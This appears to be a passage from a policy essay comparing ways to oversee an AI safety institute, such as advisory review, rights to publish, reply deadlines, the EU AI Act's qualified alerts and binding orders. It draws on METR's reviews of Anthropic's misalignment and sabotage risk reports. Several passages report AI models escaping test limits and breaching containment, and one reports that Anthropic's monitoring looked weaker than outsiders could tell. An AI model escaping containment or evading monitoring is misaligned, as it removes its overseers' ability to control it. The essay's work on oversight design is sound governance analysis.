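Supporters of purely advisory oversight can argue that access matters more than power. Officials will probably show more of their work to someone who can't embarrass them, and an adviser who sees a draft can correct it before anyone has defended it in public. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed drafts from the AI developer Anthropic. It examined an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, first in a version of 11 February and then in one it received on 3 March (METR 2026). It also reviewed a report on the automation of AI research twice, the second time allowing for changes it expected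 Anthropic to make (METR 2026). Neither case proves that METR caused the changes, but METR gave its views while Anthropic was still revising.

Advice alone has changed what agencies publish, as when the EPA dropped a disputed sentence about fracking. In the hypothetical case, though, the director already knows the argument for a warning and has a reason to reject it, since the institute wants early access to the developer's next model. That case is more like the British tax cuts of 2022, which went ahead despite the budget watchdog's private warning.

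Good access may not last, as the US nuclear safety board found in 2026. An overseer that relies on access needs a right to it that the institute can't withdraw.

### A right to publish

An overseer with the right to publish can give the institute notice first. On day 6, it could tell the director that it will issue its own warning on day 12. The institute could use those six days to correct mistakes or publish first. After day 12, a bank that had planned to install the model could wait, and a legislative committee could summon the director.

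Overseers arguably need at least the power to publish, because their other powers are hard to use without it. If the institute sends a feeble reply or disobeys an order, outsiders can't object unless they find out. The earlier evidence partly supports this. Publication seems to have helped with budget forecasts, but it didn't stop British ministers from banning nitrous oxide.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how publication can work when some of the evidence is secret, although they concern a company and not a government institute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. The reviewers tended to agree, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from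 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. This is a good sign, but it's a single review, and its main conclusion suited Anthropic. A reviewer who knows about a veto may also soften a draft before the company sees it, and readers couldn't tell from the published text.

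METR had better terms for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. Under the same terms, METR publicly disagreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), saying that models from July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

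Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. White (2026) conceded on Anthropic's behalf, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

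An institute could accept the same terms from its overseer. In the invented case, the institute could remove the description of the trick from the overseer's report, but not the conclusion that it should have warned people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could try this in the review it asked METR to carry out after AISI's July 2026 hacking tests went wrong.

Publishing findings could make some developers less willing to cooperate with an institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. The month before, AISI had published its report on the July incident, which named Anthropic's models. The timing doesn't establish that the report led to Anthropic's decision, and in December a minister told Parliament that AISI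 still had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. But developers can clearly decline testing, and when they do, the overseer has no tests to examine.

### A reply within seven days

In this design, the overseer sends its recommendation on day 6, and the institute must reply with reasons by day 13, a week before the model's release. If the institute had 45 days, as the US Energy Secretary does, its reply would be due on day 51, a month after the release.

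Governments can answer quickly when they have to. British MPs may name the day on which they want a written answer, and UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) contains an example. On 30 November 2026 an MP asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. A minister replied on 3 December that Britain engages regularly with the United States on AI and that foreign ministers had discussed it at a recent meeting. The minister didn't say whether either matter had come up.

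An overseer can also get a reply when no statute requires one. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee gave the AI minister two weeks to answer questions about AI models escaping their test limits. Her main leverage was publicity, since she said she intended to publish both her letter and the reply.

Those who think replies matter most can argue that a reply makes an official take responsibility for a choice that might otherwise go unrecorded. The director in the invented case would have to write down why silence was better than a warning. "The developer objected" would look like a weak reason in writing, and a director who noticed this while drafting might change the decision.

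No one has shown that a duty to reply makes agencies adopt more advice, because the published adoption rates don't isolate its effect. The strongest case for the duty comes from the EPA's loss in court over soot, but an AI safety institute has no comparable legal standard for deciding when to publish. A reply would therefore matter mostly to people who could read it and embarrass the director. Even without this duty, an overseer with a right to publish could usually get some answer by announcing that the institute had declined to give one.

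### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union has a system close to this design, but its experts monitor AI models, not the conduct of the EU AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The European Commission, acting through the Office, then "may exercise" its powers (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*), which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting changes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

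The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must vote to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
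4. If the Office decides to act, three panel members advise on the measures. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

The regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. That is strange, because the Office must give reasons for refusing to help the panel get information from a company, which is less serious. If the panel sent an alert on day 6 of the invented case, the Office could wait until day 20, the day of the release, to decide, and one question about the evidence could push the decision past that date.

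The panel also has limited access to information. At least a third of its members must support a request for company documents, and the Office may refuse it. If the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the documents. If an alert relied on such documents and passed with the minimum of 31 votes, at least 28 of those votes would come from members who had not seen them.

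The panel does not control publication either. A secretariat run jointly by the AI Office and the Commission's research centre publishes the panel's opinions online, leaving out trade secrets, other confidential business information and anything that would harm the EU's strategic interests. The panel's members are better protected than many American advisers. They serve two-year terms, and the regulation provides for ending a term early only if a member resigns or breaks its rules on independence or confidentiality. The Commission can still decline to renew a member's term.

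The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. In August the Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and three weeks later it sent companies its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then supplied questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked both companies about every case of a model breaching containment and what they had changed since.

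The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to late November, mentions no qualified alert. Counting alerts would therefore put the panel's influence at zero, even though the Office has already used the panel's questions. The alert may be untested partly because informal advice has been enough so far and partly because the panel is only six months old. The law is also unsettled, with Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reporting doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

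### A binding order

On day 6 the overseer orders the institute to publish a warning by day 10. The institute must obey or persuade a court to intervene. Under every other design, a determined director could stay silent without going to court.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI developer give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, so that they could verify safety commitments and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that this arrangement would be no check at all, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

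The strongest of these objections is that the institute could revoke the overseer's authority, and the comparison with banks supports it, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But the objection supports putting the overseer's powers in a statute, whatever those powers are. A right to publish that the institute can't withdraw would answer it without giving the overseer a veto.

Binding power has also worked badly where politicians could replace the people who held it, as with the American vaccine committee. After *Braidwood*, an American overseer with binding power would probably need either Senate-confirmed members or a supervisor who could dismiss its members and block its decisions. The obvious supervisor for an overseer of the American AI centre is the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the centre.

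The overseer could also be wrong. If the warning leads attackers to the trick on day 11, no later ruling can undo that. A mistaken order to suspend a risky test would only delay the test, so binding power is safer for suspending tests. Even that power would not have prevented AISI's accident in July 2026, because nobody noticed the problem for three days.

The easiest binding power to justify is the power to compel the institute to hand over information, such as test results and internal emails. This power doesn't let the overseer make decisions for the institute, so ministers have less reason to capture the overseer. Its other powers would be of little use without that information.

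Two American proposals for regulating developers address the separate question of whether anyone could stop the release itself on day 20. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses both proposals, the Frontier Act and a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, thought it would make blocking a dangerous model extremely hard for the executive branch. If Calvin is right, and an overseer forced an institute to publish, customers and the developer might be the only ones who could act on the warning before the release.

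### Findings the public can't see

Some findings would be dangerous to publish in full, and the American government already treats its method for deciding which models to test as classified. In such cases, an overseer could send the full report to a legislative committee in confidence and publish a summary. Following METR's practice, the overseer would give its conclusion in the summary, disclose that material was missing and say whether the conclusion depended on it.

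A dispute in Britain shows why the law should set out this route in advance. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on the company's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. Byrne replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee.

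Byrne had to ask the company that made the redactions, but a statute could let an institute's overseer send its full report to a named committee without asking the institute or the developer. In the hypothetical case, the committee could learn about the trick on day 6 and question the director privately before the release. In the public summary, the overseer might disclose only that the institute had found a serious flaw in a model due out that month and that the overseer would have issued a warning. Many people would guess which model it was, so the overseer would have to decide whether even that revealed too much.

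Confidential reporting also has weaknesses. Legislators can't campaign on information they aren't allowed to repeat, and the governing party may control the committee. A leak could make developers less willing to share their next model. Voters can't tell whether the committee acted on a secret warning.

A time limit on secrecy would reduce that last problem. In the invented case, the main reason for secrecy ends when the developer fixes the flaw on day 30, so the overseer could publish the full report soon afterwards. Intelligence agencies' methods for measuring hacking ability may need protection for years, so the overseer could review that secrecy every year and publish the number of findings it was still withholding.
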